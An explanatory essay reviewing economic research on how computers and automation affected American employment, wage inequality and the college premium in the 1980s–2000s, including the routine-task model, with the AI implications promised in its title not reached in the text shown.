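# How computers and automation changed jobs, wages and profits in the 1990s and 2000s, and what this implies for AI

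## Computers at work since the 1970s, and how their effects are measured

Economists call computers, software and the networks that connect them information and communication technology (ICT). Large organisations ran computers from the 1950s, but the machines started to become cheap enough for ordinary offices, shops and factories only around 1980. By 2001 just over half of American workers used one in their jobs. Over the same decades pay in the United States grew much more unequal, and the earnings gap between university graduates and people who had stopped at high school widened. Economists have argued ever since about whether computers caused the change in pay, and how. Part of that debate concerns automation, the use of machines or software for tasks that workers used to perform. The debate has become topical again because AI systems now do office work that earlier software could not,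 and the computer era is the most recent precedent with several decades of data.

### The price of computing

Nordhaus's *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* provides the longest price series. It rates the performance of machines from nineteenth-century calculators to the personal computers of 2006 and calculates the cost of a fixed amount of computation on each, adjusted for inflation. That cost fell by about 31% a year between 1945 and 1980 and by about 47% a year after 1980. At the later rate, a calculation that costs a dollar today would cost four cents in five years. The decline was slowest between 1975 and 1985, at roughly 19% a year, and fastest over the next ten years, at roughly 52%.

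The US government's price index for computers and peripherals fell by about 16% a year between 1990 and 2004. Nordhaus's measure of the price of computing power fell much faster, by about 44% a year over most of the same period, but the official rate still halved prices about every four years. One reason for the difference is that the price of a computer also covers drives, ports, software and assembly, which get cheaper more slowly. In late 2005 a Dell desktop cost $809, of which the Intel processor accounted for $218. For an employer deciding whether to give a clerk a computer, the price of the whole machine is probably the better guide, though it leaves out training and the disruption of changing how an office works.

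Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, took new types of chip and cloud computing into account and found that the cost of computation kept falling quickly after 2000 and that the decline slowed only from the mid-2010s.

### From the machine room to the desk

According to *Access Denied* (Kominski and Newburger, 1999), computing equipment that filled buildings and cost millions of dollars in the 1950s had shrunk by the late 1980s to a single chip that cost a few dollars to make. Personal computers went on sale around 1980. By the autumn of 1989, nearly one in three Americans aged three and over used a computer somewhere, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *The Growing Use of Computers*.

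Most adults first used computers at work. The figures below come from *Computer Use in the United States* (Newburger 1999), the Census Bureau's report on four surveys.

| October of | Employed adults using a computer at work | Households with a computer |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 24.6% | 8.2% |
| 1989 | 36.8% | 15.0% |
| 1993 | 45.8% | 22.8% |
| 1997 | 49.8% | 36.6% |

The internet arrived later than the computer and spread faster. In 1997, 16.6% of employed adults used it at work. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Computer and Internet Use at Work in 2001* (2002) found that 38.4% of workers used the internet or e-mail on the job and 53.5% used a computer. The Bureau cautions that its 2001 survey is not strictly comparable with earlier ones, so the exact size of the increase is uncertain. Still, the figures suggest that few workers started using computers in the late 1990s, while many who already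 used them went online. Of those who used a computer at work in 2001, 72% used it for the internet or e-mail, 67% for word processing, 62% for spreadsheets or databases and 15% for programming.

Computer use at work varied widely by education and industry. Newburger reports that in 1997, 75.0% of employed college graduates used a computer at work, compared with 36.4% of workers with only a high-school diploma and 11.9% of those without a diploma. In 2001, 81.4% of workers in finance, insurance and real estate used one, compared with 21.3% in construction.

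### What happened to pay

In 1980, a full-time worker who earned more than 90% of other full-time workers made about 3.8 times as much a week as one who earned more than only 10% of them. By 2005, the ratio was about 4.9. These figures come from Goldin and Katz (2007), *Long-Run Changes in the U.S. Wage Structure*, which uses data from the government's household survey.

The widening came in two stages. Until about 1987 the top gained on the middle and the middle gained on the bottom. After that the top went on pulling away, while the gap between the middle and the bottom stopped growing and even shrank slightly. (Economists link this second stage to job polarization, the growth of high-wage and low-wage occupations at the expense of middle-wage ones.)

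The college premium is the percentage by which college graduates' wages exceed those of workers with only a high-school education. Autor, Goldin and Katz (2020), in *Extending the Race between Education and Technology*, put it at about 49% in 1979 and 96% in 2017. Estimates vary with the method and with who counts as a graduate. Bengali, Valletta and Zhao (2025), in *Explaining Stagnation in the College Wage Premium*, compared the weekly pay of people with exactly a college degree with that of people with exactly a high-school diploma, and found a gap of 75% in 2023. Most of the growth in this gap since 1961 came between about 1980 and 2000, and it has since ranged from 67% to 80%. They also found that part of the men's premium came from a fall in male high-school graduates' pay, after inflation, for most of the period since 1980. Among women, both groups' pay rose, and college graduates'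 pay rose faster until about 2000.

Goldin and Katz estimated how much of the rise in wage inequality between 1980 and 2005 came from higher returns to schooling. They recalculated each worker's 1980 wage using the 2005 return to each year of schooling, did the reverse for 2005 wages, and averaged the two results. Higher returns accounted for 65% of the increase in the variance of hourly wages, a standard measure of their spread. With later data, Autor, Goldin and Katz put the share at 75% for 1980 to 2000 but only 38% for 2000 to 2017, when much of the new inequality was among graduates. Katz writes in *Beyond the Race between Education and Technology* that overall wage inequality rose until around 2015 and has narrowed modestly since.

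Computers are one of several proposed explanations for rising wage inequality. Others include foreign trade, weaker unions, a lower minimum wage after inflation, and looser social norms about high pay. Goldin and Katz think each of these other factors probably played some part.

### The economics of demand for labour

A machine is a *substitute* for a worker if employers want less of that worker's labour when the machine gets cheaper, and a *complement* if they want more. Payroll software is a substitute for a clerk who adds up hours and deductions by hand. A legal database is a complement to a lawyer, who can search every published judgment in a minute instead of going to the library. She does better research in an hour, so the hour is worth more to the firm. One machine can be both, as the word processor was a substitute for the typist and a complement to the person writing the report.

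*Relative demand* is how many workers of one kind employers want for each worker of another kind, at given wages. Suppose a bank with 20 graduates and 80 other staff decides, with no change in pay, that it would rather have 30 and 70. It still wants 100 workers, but its relative demand for graduates has risen. Economists call technical change that has this effect skill-biased.

The *elasticity of substitution* measures how readily employers replace one input with another when their relative price changes. If a café can swap one brand of milk for another without anyone noticing, the elasticity between them is very high, and a small difference in price will decide which it buys. Between a surgeon and a porter it is close to zero. Graduates and non-graduates lie somewhere in between, and Autor, Goldin and Katz use the elasticity, written σ, to connect the numbers of each to their pay:

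ln(graduate wage ÷ non-graduate wage) = (1/σ) × [D − ln(graduates ÷ non-graduates)]

Here ln is the natural logarithm and D is relative demand. The estimated value of σ is about 1.6, within the usual range of 1 to 2.5. With that value, a 10% increase in the number of graduates per non-graduate lowers the wage ratio by about 6%. If graduates had earned 1.5 times as much as non-graduates, they would then earn about 1.41 times as much. A higher σ would make the fall smaller, because employers could more easily give the additional graduates work that non-graduates had done.

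The equation's weak point is that nobody observes D. Economists infer it from wages and numbers of workers, as the change in demand needed to make the two sides balance, and then have to say what it consists of. Autor, Goldin and Katz attribute it mainly to technology but acknowledge that it could also include the decline of unions or of egalitarian pay norms. A rise in D therefore doesn't prove that computers had any effect, so much of the research described below measures computers or tasks directly.

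The *labour share* is the part of national, industry or company income that goes to workers rather than owners. A company that adds $10 million of value to its materials in a year and spends $6.5 million of it on pay has a labour share of 65%. If new software raises the value added to $12 million and pay to $7 million, the labour share falls to 58% even though the staff earn more.

### Surveys, job dictionaries and company records

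Most of the wage figures above come from the Current Population Survey (CPS), in which the Census Bureau interviews about 50,000 to 60,000 households a month, mainly to measure unemployment. The workplace computer figures began as an add-on to a survey about school enrolment. Kominski and Newburger recount that Census staff were preparing the October 1984 enrolment questions when they discussed with education officials whether to ask about computers too. The question about work was crude. In 2001 it was "Do you use a computer at your main job?", so a programmer and a warehouse hand who checked one screen a day would both have answered yes. The ten-yearly census has far larger samples than the CPS, so it is better for studying small occupations and local areas.

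Neither source records in detail what people do at work, so researchers turned to the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, which the US Department of Labor first published in 1939 to help public employment offices place job seekers. Its examiners observed workplaces and scored more than 12,000 narrowly defined occupations on 44 characteristics, including training time, physical demands and required aptitudes. *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (Autor, Levy and Murnane, 2003) applied these scores to about 450 broader census occupations to estimate how the mix of tasks in the economy changed between 1960 and 1998.

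Autor, Levy and Murnane acknowledged several faults in the Dictionary of Occupational Titles. Examiners had sampled few service jobs, defined some characteristics loosely and left out important skills. The scores also have no natural unit, so a step from 2 to 3 need not equal a step from 3 to 4. The researchers therefore converted each score to a rank in the 1960 distribution. The dictionary was also rarely revised. It captures people's movement between occupations well, but is much poorer at capturing change within an occupation, for which they had to compare the 1977 and 1991 editions. The Department of Labor has since replaced the dictionary with O*NET, a more up-to-date database, but they judged O*NET unsuitable for tracing change over time.

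Industry accounts are government tables that show what each industry produces, pays its workers and invests in equipment and software. Researchers who study the labour share depend on them. The accounts contain nothing about individual workers, and someone has to decide how to divide a self-employed plumber's income between pay and profit.

Matched employer-employee records provide some of what the accounts lack. Statistical agencies build them from tax or social-insurance filings, linking each worker to an employer year after year. Researchers can then see what happened to a firm's workers, including those who left, after it bought new machinery. The records usually include earnings but often omit hours and occupation, because tax offices gather only the information they need to collect tax.

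### Why correlation is not enough

In 1997, college graduates were about six times as likely to use a computer at work as people without a high-school diploma. If computer users earned more, computers may have made them more productive, or employers may have bought computers for people they already paid well. Employing many graduates may also have led firms to find more uses for computers. The type of job mattered too. In 1997, 56.5% of employed women used a computer at work, compared with 44.1% of employed men, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics attributes a similar gap in 2001 largely to the number of women in clerical, managerial and professional jobs.

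Autor, Levy and Murnane write that the ideal experiment would take two identical economies that did not trade with anyone and let the price of computing collapse in only one. Researchers instead look for differences in exposure that computers cannot have caused. These three measured how much of each industry's work in 1960, before computers mattered to most employers, consisted of routine tasks, meaning those a machine could do by following explicit rules. Across 140 industries, those with a routine share 10 percentage points higher in 1960 had about 13 points more computer use by 1997. But the 1960 share explained only a tenth of the variation in adoption between industries, and industries with more routine work may also have differed in other ways, such as their exposure to imports.

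Sometimes a government creates conditions closer to those of an experiment. Katz lists the introduction of broadband in Norway as one such case. When a network reaches some towns before others for reasons unrelated to the employers there, economists can compare firms that have it with similar firms that don't yet.

Comparing industries shows whether the mix of workers changed most where computers spread fastest, but not where people went when they left an industry.

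Comparing places avoids some of that problem, because local totals count both the job a clerk loses at an insurer and the job the same clerk gets at a hospital a month later. But places differ to begin with. Kusmin, an economist at the US Department of Agriculture, found that the gap in workplace computer use between metropolitan and other areas widened from about 10 percentage points in 1984 to about 13 in 1993. He traced part of the gap to the larger share of self-employed and less educated workers in rural areas. Local differences also don't add up to a national effect. If software makes insurance cheaper everywhere, customers in every town gain, and a comparison between towns would not show that gain.

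Studies of single firms and plants show most directly how computers change work. Katz cites case studies of financial services, car repair, valve manufacturing and steel, in which researchers could observe what managers changed when the equipment arrived. But early buyers tend to be better run than late ones, which makes the effect of the equipment itself hard to isolate, and a firm that hires after computerising may be taking business from a rival that is laying people off. Records that follow individual workers show who was harmed by a change and for how long, if researchers can find similar workers it did not affect. These records do not show the jobs that the same technology created for other people.

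## Whether computers raised demand for educated workers

Between 1963 and 1987 the number of college graduates in the American workforce grew much faster than the number of workers who had stopped at high school, yet graduates' relative pay was higher in the late 1980s than at any other time in the period. Other things being equal, the growth in their numbers should have lowered their relative pay, so employers' demand for graduates must have grown at least as fast. Many economists concluded that computers were responsible.

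### Supply, demand and the college premium

Katz and Murphy (1992), in *Changes in Relative Wages, 1963-1987*, supplied the model that most later work builds on. Its central equation, given earlier, sets the logarithm of the graduate wage ratio equal to 1/σ times the difference between relative demand and relative supply. They applied it to 25 years of CPS records on about 1.4 million workers, and divided all labour into college and high-school labour. They counted a worker with some college but no degree as 0.69 of a high-school graduate plus 0.29 of a college graduate, because this group's pay tended to move with the pay of the other two in roughly those proportions.

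Since demand cannot be observed, Katz and Murphy assumed that it grew at a steady rate and estimated that rate together with σ. The result was:

ln(graduate wage ÷ high-school wage) = −0.709 × ln(college labour ÷ high-school labour) + 0.033 × years + a constant

The figure 0.709 is 1/σ, so σ is about 1.41, a little below the later estimate of 1.6. In the earlier example, graduates earned 1.5 times as much as other workers and their relative number rose by 10%. With the lower σ, the wage ratio falls to 1.40 instead of 1.41. Relative demand would have to grow by the same 10% to keep the ratio at 1.5, whatever the value of σ. It would have to grow by about 20% to raise the ratio to 1.6, because each additional 1% on the ratio requires about 1.4% more demand.

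The relative supply of graduates grew by about 4.5% a year. Their wage premium swung widely but had almost no overall trend, so relative demand must also have grown by about 4.5% a year. Changes in supply growth caused most of the swings. Graduate numbers grew unusually fast in the 1970s, and the wage ratio among workers with up to five years' experience fell from 1.61 in 1969 to 1.44 in 1979. Growth in graduate numbers slowed in the 1980s, and by 1987 the ratio had risen to 1.82.

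On this reading, steady growth in demand was enough to raise the premium in the 1980s once supply stopped keeping pace, even without a sudden burst of new technology. Goldin and Katz came to a similar view from records going back to 1915. They found that demand for educated workers did not grow especially fast after 1980, while growth in the supply slowed considerably, mostly because educational attainment rose more slowly among Americans born since about 1950. Unskilled immigration explained only a small part of the slowdown.

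Katz and Murphy were wary of their own estimate. It came from 25 yearly observations, each closely related to the one before, and its standard error is consistent with a σ from about 1 to 2.4. If σ is 1 or less, demand grew fairly steadily. If it is as high as 4, demand growth slowed in the 1970s and then sped up greatly in the 1980s, just as personal computers arrived. Data on wages and worker numbers alone cannot show which of these happened.

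Katz and Murphy also found that about a third of the growth in demand for graduates came from jobs moving into industries and occupations that had always employed many of them. Foreign trade had little effect until the large deficits of the 1980s, and its effect was small even then. Most of the growth took place within industries and occupations, as employers in the same line of business came to want more graduates. Katz and Murphy thought technology was the likely reason, but their study did not measure it.

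### Do computers raise the pay of the people who use them?

In *How Computers Have Changed the Wage Structure* (1991, published as a journal article in 1993), Krueger asked whether people who used a computer at work earned more than similar people who did not. He used the CPS computer surveys of October 1984 and October 1989, with wage data on about 13,000 workers in each. In 1989 computer users earned 38.4% more an hour, but much of that gap reflected other differences between users and non-users. Adjusting for education, experience, sex, race, union membership and other characteristics reduced it to 20.6%. Adding 44 occupational categories reduced it to 13.9%, and adding 48 industries reduced it to 11.4%.

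Employers might still have given computers to people they already valued for qualities that surveys don't record, and Krueger tried to rule this out in several ways. If computer use were only a sign of ability, people who used a computer only at home should earn about as much as people who used one only at work. In 1989, home-only users earned 7% more than people who used no computer, while work-only users earned about 18% more. Among secretaries, those who used a computer earned about 6% more than the others in 1984 and 9% more in 1989. Temporary-work agencies in four cities reported a typical rate of $12.77 an hour for a secretary with computer skills and $9.14 for an otherwise identical secretary without them.

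Krueger then estimated how much of the growing reward for education came from computers. Each additional year of schooling was associated with about 7.6% higher pay in 1984 and 8.6% in 1989. When he held computer use constant, the figures were 6.9% and 7.5%. This adjustment reduced the increase from 1.0 to 0.6 percentage points, so by this calculation computers accounted for about 40% of it. The calculation assumes that using a computer raised people's pay. If computers went to people who would have earned more anyway, the 40% would not be an effect of computers.

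In *The Returns to Computer Use Revisited* (1996, final version 1997), DiNardo and Pischke tested the premium using a West German survey that asked nearly 30,000 workers which tools they used on the job. The survey was carried out in 1979, 1985/86 and 1991/92. In 1991/92, computer users earned about 19% more than comparable workers, close to Krueger's American figure. But people who used a telephone earned about 15% more, and people who used a pen or pencil about 14% more. In 1985/86, people who worked sitting down earned about 11% more than those who did not. Users of hammers, screwdrivers and similar hand tools earned less than other workers in every survey.

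DiNardo and Pischke argued that a computer, like a pencil, could be a sign of a desk job rather than a cause of higher pay. Desk jobs pay better, often for skills that surveys miss. The two also found that in 1979 about two-thirds of the Germans who knew how to use a computer did not use one at work, yet were paid about as well as if they did. Employers may have been paying them for being unusually enterprising. A French study that followed the same workers over time found that their pay rose by less than 1% when they started using a computer, although users earned 7% more than non-users at any one moment. But in British data, about two-thirds of the premium remained in a similar comparison.

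DiNardo and Pischke also questioned Krueger's checks. He had shown that controlling for young workers' test scores hardly changed the computer premium, but people with higher scores in that sample did not earn more, so the scores were a poor measure of what employers pay for. DiNardo and Pischke argued that the standard method could not distinguish the wage premium for using a computer from the one for using a pencil, but they did not claim to have shown that the computer premium was false.

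*The Returns to Pencil Use Revisited* (Spitz-Oener, 2007) repeated the test with the next wave of the German survey. The table shows how much more workers earned if they used each tool, holding their use of the other tools constant so that the figure for pencils excludes extra pay associated with computers. The percentages are converted from the original logarithms, and those for the first three waves come from DiNardo and Pischke.

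| Tool | 1979 | 1985/86 | 1991/92 | 1998/99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer | 6.8% | 11.1% | 13.4% | 15.7% |
| Calculator | 1.7% | 5.4% | 4.5% | 5.2% |
| Telephone | 7.5% | 4.4% | 4.6% | −1.9% |
| Pen or pencil | 6.4% | 3.1% | 3.6% | 0.3% |
| Working while sitting | 6.0% | 5.1% | not asked | 6.7% |

By 1998/99 the pencil premium had vanished and the computer premium had grown. Spitz-Oener suggested that computer users, unlike pencil users, had moved towards analysis and dealing with people, which employers rewarded. Controlling for the worker's job, employer and occupation reduced the computer premium to about 8%. The published version, *Returns to pencil use revisited* (2008), gives a range of 8 to 15%.

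This reply is less decisive than it looks. The share of surveyed Germans who used a pen or pencil at work was 66% in 1991/92 and 92% in Spitz-Oener's sample for 1998/99, where many pencil users were mechanics, electricians and nurses. Once nearly everyone used a pencil, using one no longer distinguished desk workers, so the pencil premium could disappear even if computer use was still a sign of a good job. People who worked sitting down also still earned 6.7% more, though sitting did not make them that much more productive. Some of the computer premium is probably real, particularly for people such as secretaries whose main tool changed, but we cannot tell how much from these regressions.

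The pencil test also matters less to the larger question than the attention it received suggests. If computers make graduates more productive, firms compete to hire them, which raises the pay even of graduates who don't use computers. A comparison of users with equally educated non-users could then find no difference in pay, even though computers had raised the pay of both. And a premium for secretaries who can use a word processor does not by itself widen the pay gap between graduates and workers with only a high-school education. To find out whether computers raised demand for graduates, economists needed to look at whom employers hired.

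### Industries that bought computers

*Computing Inequality* (Autor, Katz and Krueger, 1997) did this for American industries. It first used the supply-and-demand model to estimate demand for graduates in each decade from 1940. Demand grew faster on average between 1970 and 1995 than between 1940 and 1970. In the 1970s the supply of graduates accelerated even more than demand, so the college premium did not rise. The premium rose once supply growth returned to normal in the 1980s.

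They then compared industries and found that the acceleration came entirely from employers within each industry raising the educated share of their workforce, which economists call *skill upgrading*, rather than from jobs moving between industries. Upgrading had sped up most in industries where more employees had begun to use computers, where each worker had more computer equipment and where computers made up a larger share of investment. The final version of *Computing Inequality* (1998) reports the same relationship in four separate data sets.

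From these comparisons the three economists concluded that computers might explain 30 to 50% of the *increase* in the growth rate of demand for skill since 1970. Suppose demand for graduates grew by 3% a year before 1970 and 4% a year afterwards. Computers would then account for 0.3 to 0.5 of the additional percentage point, and the original 3% would need some other explanation.

This is better evidence than the wage premium for individual users, because it connects computers to the demand that the model requires. But it is still a correlation, and industries that were hiring more graduates for other reasons may have bought computers for them to use. The timing also does not fit well with a sudden revolution caused by the personal computer, since demand accelerated from about 1970 and the IBM personal computer went on sale in 1981. Earlier machines could have contributed, as one estimate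 puts a third of American workers in 1971 in workplaces with access to a mainframe.

### The trouble with the 1990s

Card and DiNardo (2002), in *Skill Biased Technological Change and Rising Wage Inequality*, used another decade of data to challenge the idea that new technology had raised demand for educated workers. They first argued that economists can always attribute a rise in both the number and pay of graduates to skill-biased technical change, so no such rise could count against the explanation, which makes it uninformative. Testing it requires specifying in advance which workers a new technology should help, and when.

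Card and DiNardo found that the timing of the rise in wage inequality did not match the spread of computers. The gap between workers near the top and near the bottom of the pay scale widened by 17% between 1979 and 1999, and 13 points of that had occurred by 1984. They found no noticeable change in overall inequality from 1988 to 2000, even though offices went online in those years and the number of computers connected to the internet rose from about 1 million in 1992 to 100 million in 2000. They suspected that most of the early rise in inequality came from inflation eroding the minimum wage, which a later section examines.

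They also extended Katz and Murphy's model. Using men's pay from 1967 to 1990, they estimated σ at about 1.6, close to the earlier estimate, but including the 1990s raised it to about 3.3. When they allowed demand to accelerate after 1980, as a computer revolution would suggest, the model implied that a larger supply of graduates *raised* graduates' pay, and it predicted a much higher premium in the late 1990s than occurred. Because its estimates changed so much when ten years of data were added, the model is not a dependable guide to the effect of computers.

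Their other objections concerned particular groups of workers:

- **Women and men.** Women used computers at work more than men did, and the pay gap between them narrowed by about 15 percentage points between 1980 and 1992. That seems to fit. But among college graduates men were the heavier users, and the gap narrowed by about as much there.
- **Black and white workers.** Black workers were less likely to use a computer, so the pay gap between black and white workers should have widened in the 1980s. It stayed roughly the same.
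- **Young and old.** The college premium nearly doubled among men aged 26 to 35 and hardly rose among men aged 45 to 60.
- **Computer specialists.** Starting salaries for graduates in computer science and electrical engineering fell in the 1980s relative to those in the humanities and social sciences.

Some of these points are weaker than others. Many things affect the pay of women and black workers, so demand for educated workers could have risen without explaining every change in those groups' pay. Card and DiNardo compared computer scientists' salaries but not their numbers. By Katz and Murphy's reasoning, a rush of students into computing would lower computer scientists' relative pay even while demand for them was growing.

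The difference between young and old is more serious, because it concerns the college premium itself. In earlier work, Card and Thomas Lemieux had attributed this difference to the supply of graduates. Employers do not treat a graduate of 30 and a graduate of 55 as interchangeable, so when fewer people in a generation go to college, that generation's graduates earn a higher premium throughout their careers. After adjusting for the number of graduates in each generation, Card and Lemieux found that the return to education was about the same in the mid-1990s as in the mid-1970s. This suggests that demand accelerated little, if at all, though it is compatible with the steady growth in demand in Katz and Murphy's account.

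Card and DiNardo thought technology had probably had some effect on pay, but they rightly rejected the idea that skill-biased technical change alone explained everything that happened to American wages after 1980.

### The top half and the bottom half

Autor, Katz and Kearney gave the best answer to the timing objection in *Trends in U.S. Wage Inequality* (2005; final version 2008), a reply to what they called the "revisionist" literature. Overall inequality combines the gap between the top and the middle with the gap between the middle and the bottom. If one gap widens while the other narrows, overall inequality can stay the same.

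For example, suppose a high earner makes twice as much as a middle earner, who makes twice as much as a low earner. The high earner then makes four times as much as the low earner. If the high-to-middle ratio rises to 2.2 and the middle-to-low ratio falls to 1.82, the high-to-low ratio is still about four, so an economist who looked only at that ratio would miss both changes.

Something similar happened in the 1990s. *The Polarization of the US Labor Market*, by the same three economists, found that the wage gap between the top and the middle grew steadily for 25 years from 1980, while the gap between the middle and the bottom stopped growing after 1987. The stability that Card and DiNardo described therefore held only for overall wage inequality.

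This weakens the case for the minimum wage as the main cause. A lower minimum wage can pull down pay near the bottom, but it is hard to see how it could keep raising the pay of managers and lawyers relative to workers in the middle for 25 years. One would expect a slow, continuing rise at the top if cheaper computing kept making highly educated workers more valuable.

Separating the two halves of the wage distribution, however, preserved the argument only for the top half and left the bottom half unexplained. If computers favoured more educated workers at every level, wages in the middle should have kept rising relative to those at the bottom, where workers have less schooling on average, but after 1987 they did not.

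### Slower demand after 1990, and after 2000

The slowdown in demand for graduates also remained, and it shows up in Card and DiNardo's own figures. The relative supply of graduates grew by about 4.5% a year until 1982 and by about 2% a year afterwards. The college premium rose by about 15 log points (roughly 16% on the wage ratio) in the 1980s and was stable or rose only slightly in the 1990s. With σ at 1.41, Katz and Murphy's equation then implies that relative demand grew by about 4.5% a year in the 1980s, when the first desktop computers were spreading, but by only a little over 2% a year in the 1990s, when the web browser arrived. Other values of σ within the usual range change the size of this fall but do not remove it.

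Beaudry, Green and Sand (2016), in *The Great Reversal in the Demand for Skill and Cognitive Tasks*, argued that demand for the analytical and managerial work that graduates usually do stopped growing around 2000 and then declined, while the number of graduates kept rising. In their account, graduates took jobs that less educated people had done, and pushed some of those people into even lower-paid jobs or out of work. Their explanation is that firms needed many highly skilled people to design new computer systems and reorganise work around them, but fewer to keep those systems running afterwards.

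The college premium partly supports the claim that demand for graduates reversed. As the first section reported, the premium has stayed between 67% and 80% since about 2000. In Katz and Murphy's model, a flat premium with a growing supply of graduates means that demand was still rising, at about the same rate as supply. The wage figures alone therefore show only that demand grew more slowly, and the claim of a reversal depends on the kinds of jobs graduates took. If Beaudry, Green and Sand are right, the demand of the 1980s and 1990s came partly from the work of installing a new technology, and nobody should have expected it to last.

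Skill-biased technical change remains a reasonable explanation for part of the rise in the college premium, especially in the 1980s, but only together with the slowdown in the supply of graduates. It does not explain why demand for graduates grew more slowly while computers kept improving. It also explains little of the wage differences among people with the same schooling, even though education, experience and sex together accounted for only about a third of the variation in the American wages that Katz and Murphy studied. A model with two kinds of worker cannot account for why the lowest-paid stopped losing ground to the middle after 1987. To address this, economists in the early 2000s began sorting workers by the tasks they did as well as by their education.

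## How computers took over routine tasks

In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, Autor and colleagues sorted work by task instead of by workers' education. A payroll clerk and a hospital cleaner may have left school at the same age, so a model based only on education puts them in one group, but in 1980 a computer could do much of the clerk's work and almost none of the cleaner's. Critics had complained that the phrase "skill-biased technical change" merely names the link between computers and graduates. The three economists tried to explain that link by asking what computers can do. They argued that computers replace people in tasks whose rules a programmer can write down, and raise the value of the work people do with the results.

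### What makes a task routine

A task is routine if a machine can do it by following explicit rules. Someone has to specify in advance what the machine should do in every situation it will meet. Routine tasks include adding up invoices, monitoring the temperature of a steel line, and moving a windscreen into place on an assembly line. Machines followed such rules before electronics existed. The Jacquard loom of 1801 wove patterns from instructions punched into cards, and one surviving program, for a silk portrait of Jacquard, has more than 10,000 cards.

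Whether a task is routine does not depend on how easy people find it. Most adults can drive through city traffic or read a scrawled amount on a cheque, but in 2003 nobody could write down the rules they follow in doing so. Programmers needed those rules, so Autor and colleagues called such tasks nonroutine. The philosopher Michael Polanyi had described the difficulty in 1966: "We can know more than we can tell." Someone can study the theory of the motor car thoroughly and still be unable to drive.

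Employers can sometimes automate tasks that would otherwise be too hard for a machine by controlling the surroundings. A robot that could not find a windscreen in a cluttered garage can pick one up if the windscreen is always in the same place. A machine can also be useful without doing everything the worker did. Cash machines took over much of the bank teller's job, although they could not verify a signature or chat with customers while counting the notes.

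The table gives the economists' examples and the effect they expected computers to have. Economists also call nonroutine cognitive tasks *abstract* tasks.

| | Routine | Nonroutine |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | Record-keeping, calculation, repetitive customer service. Computers replace much of the labour. | Testing hypotheses, medical diagnosis, legal writing, selling, managing people. Computers make workers more productive. |
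| Manual | Picking and sorting, repetitive assembly. Computers replace much of the labour. | Cleaning buildings, driving trucks. Computers make little difference. |

These boundaries describe the software of the time, and a later section covers whether they still hold for AI. Machines had been replacing repetitive manual labour since the Industrial Revolution, but automating routine information processing (the top left of the table) was new. In the nineteenth century, new technology had greatly increased the number of clerks, because it created more information that people had to process by hand. Computers also increased the amount of information, but they could process it themselves.

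If "routine" only means "what computers can do", then computers replace routine work by definition, and no evidence could count against the theory. Card and DiNardo made the same criticism of skill-biased technical change. Testing the theory requires deciding which jobs are routine without looking at which jobs computers later changed. The three economists did this by using scores that government examiners had given to occupations for a different purpose.

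### A model with two kinds of work

Autor and colleagues put their argument into a simple equation for what an economy produces:

Q = (L_R + C)^(1−β) × L_N^β

Q is output, L_R is labour in routine tasks and L_N is labour in nonroutine tasks. C is computing, measured so that one unit does as much routine work as one unit of labour. β, which lies between 0 and 1, is the share of income that goes to nonroutine work. The equation adds L_R and C because an employer can freely swap one for the other. It multiplies their sum by nonroutine labour because production needs both routine and nonroutine work, and more of either makes the other more productive.

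Let ρ be the price of a unit of computing. No employer will pay a person more than ρ for work that a computer does for ρ, so the routine wage equals the price of computing. (When computers were very expensive, people did the work for less than ρ, and employers had no reason to buy the machines.)

Employers go on adding routine input, human or computer, until one more unit brings in only what it costs. If θ is the ratio of routine to nonroutine input, (L_R + C) ÷ L_N, the two wages are:

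routine wage = (1 − β) × θ^(−β) = ρ

nonroutine wage = β × θ^(1−β)

When ρ falls, employers use more routine input for each unit of nonroutine labour. θ therefore rises, and the nonroutine wage rises with it.

Suppose β is 0.5. The routine wage is then 0.5 ÷ √θ and the nonroutine wage is 0.5 × √θ, so their product is always 0.25. If the price of computing falls by 10%, the routine wage also falls by 10%, so the nonroutine wage rises by about 11% and θ rises by about 23%.

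Workers then choose again between the two kinds of work. Suppose both paid $20 a unit at first, and routine work now pays $18 and nonroutine work $22.22. A woman who can complete ten routine units or nine nonroutine units a day used to earn $200 from routine work. She would now earn only $180 from it, so she switches to nonroutine work and still earns $200. A colleague who can complete ten routine units but only 8.5 nonroutine ones also switches, but his pay falls to $189. Someone who can complete only seven nonroutine units stays in routine work and takes a 10% pay cut. Cheaper computing thus makes some people worse off even in a model where everybody finds a new job immediately and switching costs nothing.

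The economy uses more routine input than before, but fewer people supply it, so computers provide all of the increase and also replace some of the work people used to do. The model assumes that computers can perfectly replace routine labour, which simplifies the algebra, but the argument requires only that they replace routine labour more readily than nonroutine labour. The model leaves out nonroutine manual work such as cleaning, so it doesn't cover the pay of many of the lowest earners.

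All industries face the same price of computing, but they differ in how much of their work is routine. The economists could therefore test their prediction that industries starting with the most routine work would buy the most computing as its price fell, and would then see the largest shift in what their employees did.

### Five scores for every occupation

The *Dictionary of Occupational Titles* has no characteristic called "routine", so Autor and colleagues picked five that seemed closest to the types of task in their theory. They ranked jobs against those of 1960 on a scale from 1 to 100, in units called centiles. The average worker of 1960 is at 50 on every measure.

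| Type of task | Score used | Examples | Change in average, 1970–1998 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonroutine analytic | Mathematics required | Calculating profit and loss, analysing aircraft designs | +6.8 |
| Nonroutine interactive | Direction, control and planning | Designing buildings, prosecuting in court | +11.5 |
| Routine cognitive | Working to set limits, tolerances or standards | Measuring bottles with gauges, checking voter lists | −8.7 |
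| Routine manual | Finger dexterity | Packing fruit, attaching hands to watches | −4.3 |
| Nonroutine manual | Coordination of eye, hand and foot | Driving a bus, pruning trees | −4.9 |

If a tenth of all workers moved from jobs at the 80th centile of routine cognitive work to jobs at the 30th, the average would fall by 5 centiles. A fall of 8.7 centiles is therefore a large change in which jobs people held, but it does not mean that they spent 8.7% less of their time on routine tasks. The totals are approximate, because the figures switch from the census to the CPS in 1980, and for that year the two sources differ by up to two centiles.

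The timing fits the theory fairly well. Both kinds of routine work grew in the 1960s. Routine cognitive work stopped growing in the 1970s and then declined steeply, while routine manual work began to decline only in the 1980s. Most of the decline happened within industries, so it did not come mainly from customers buying different things.

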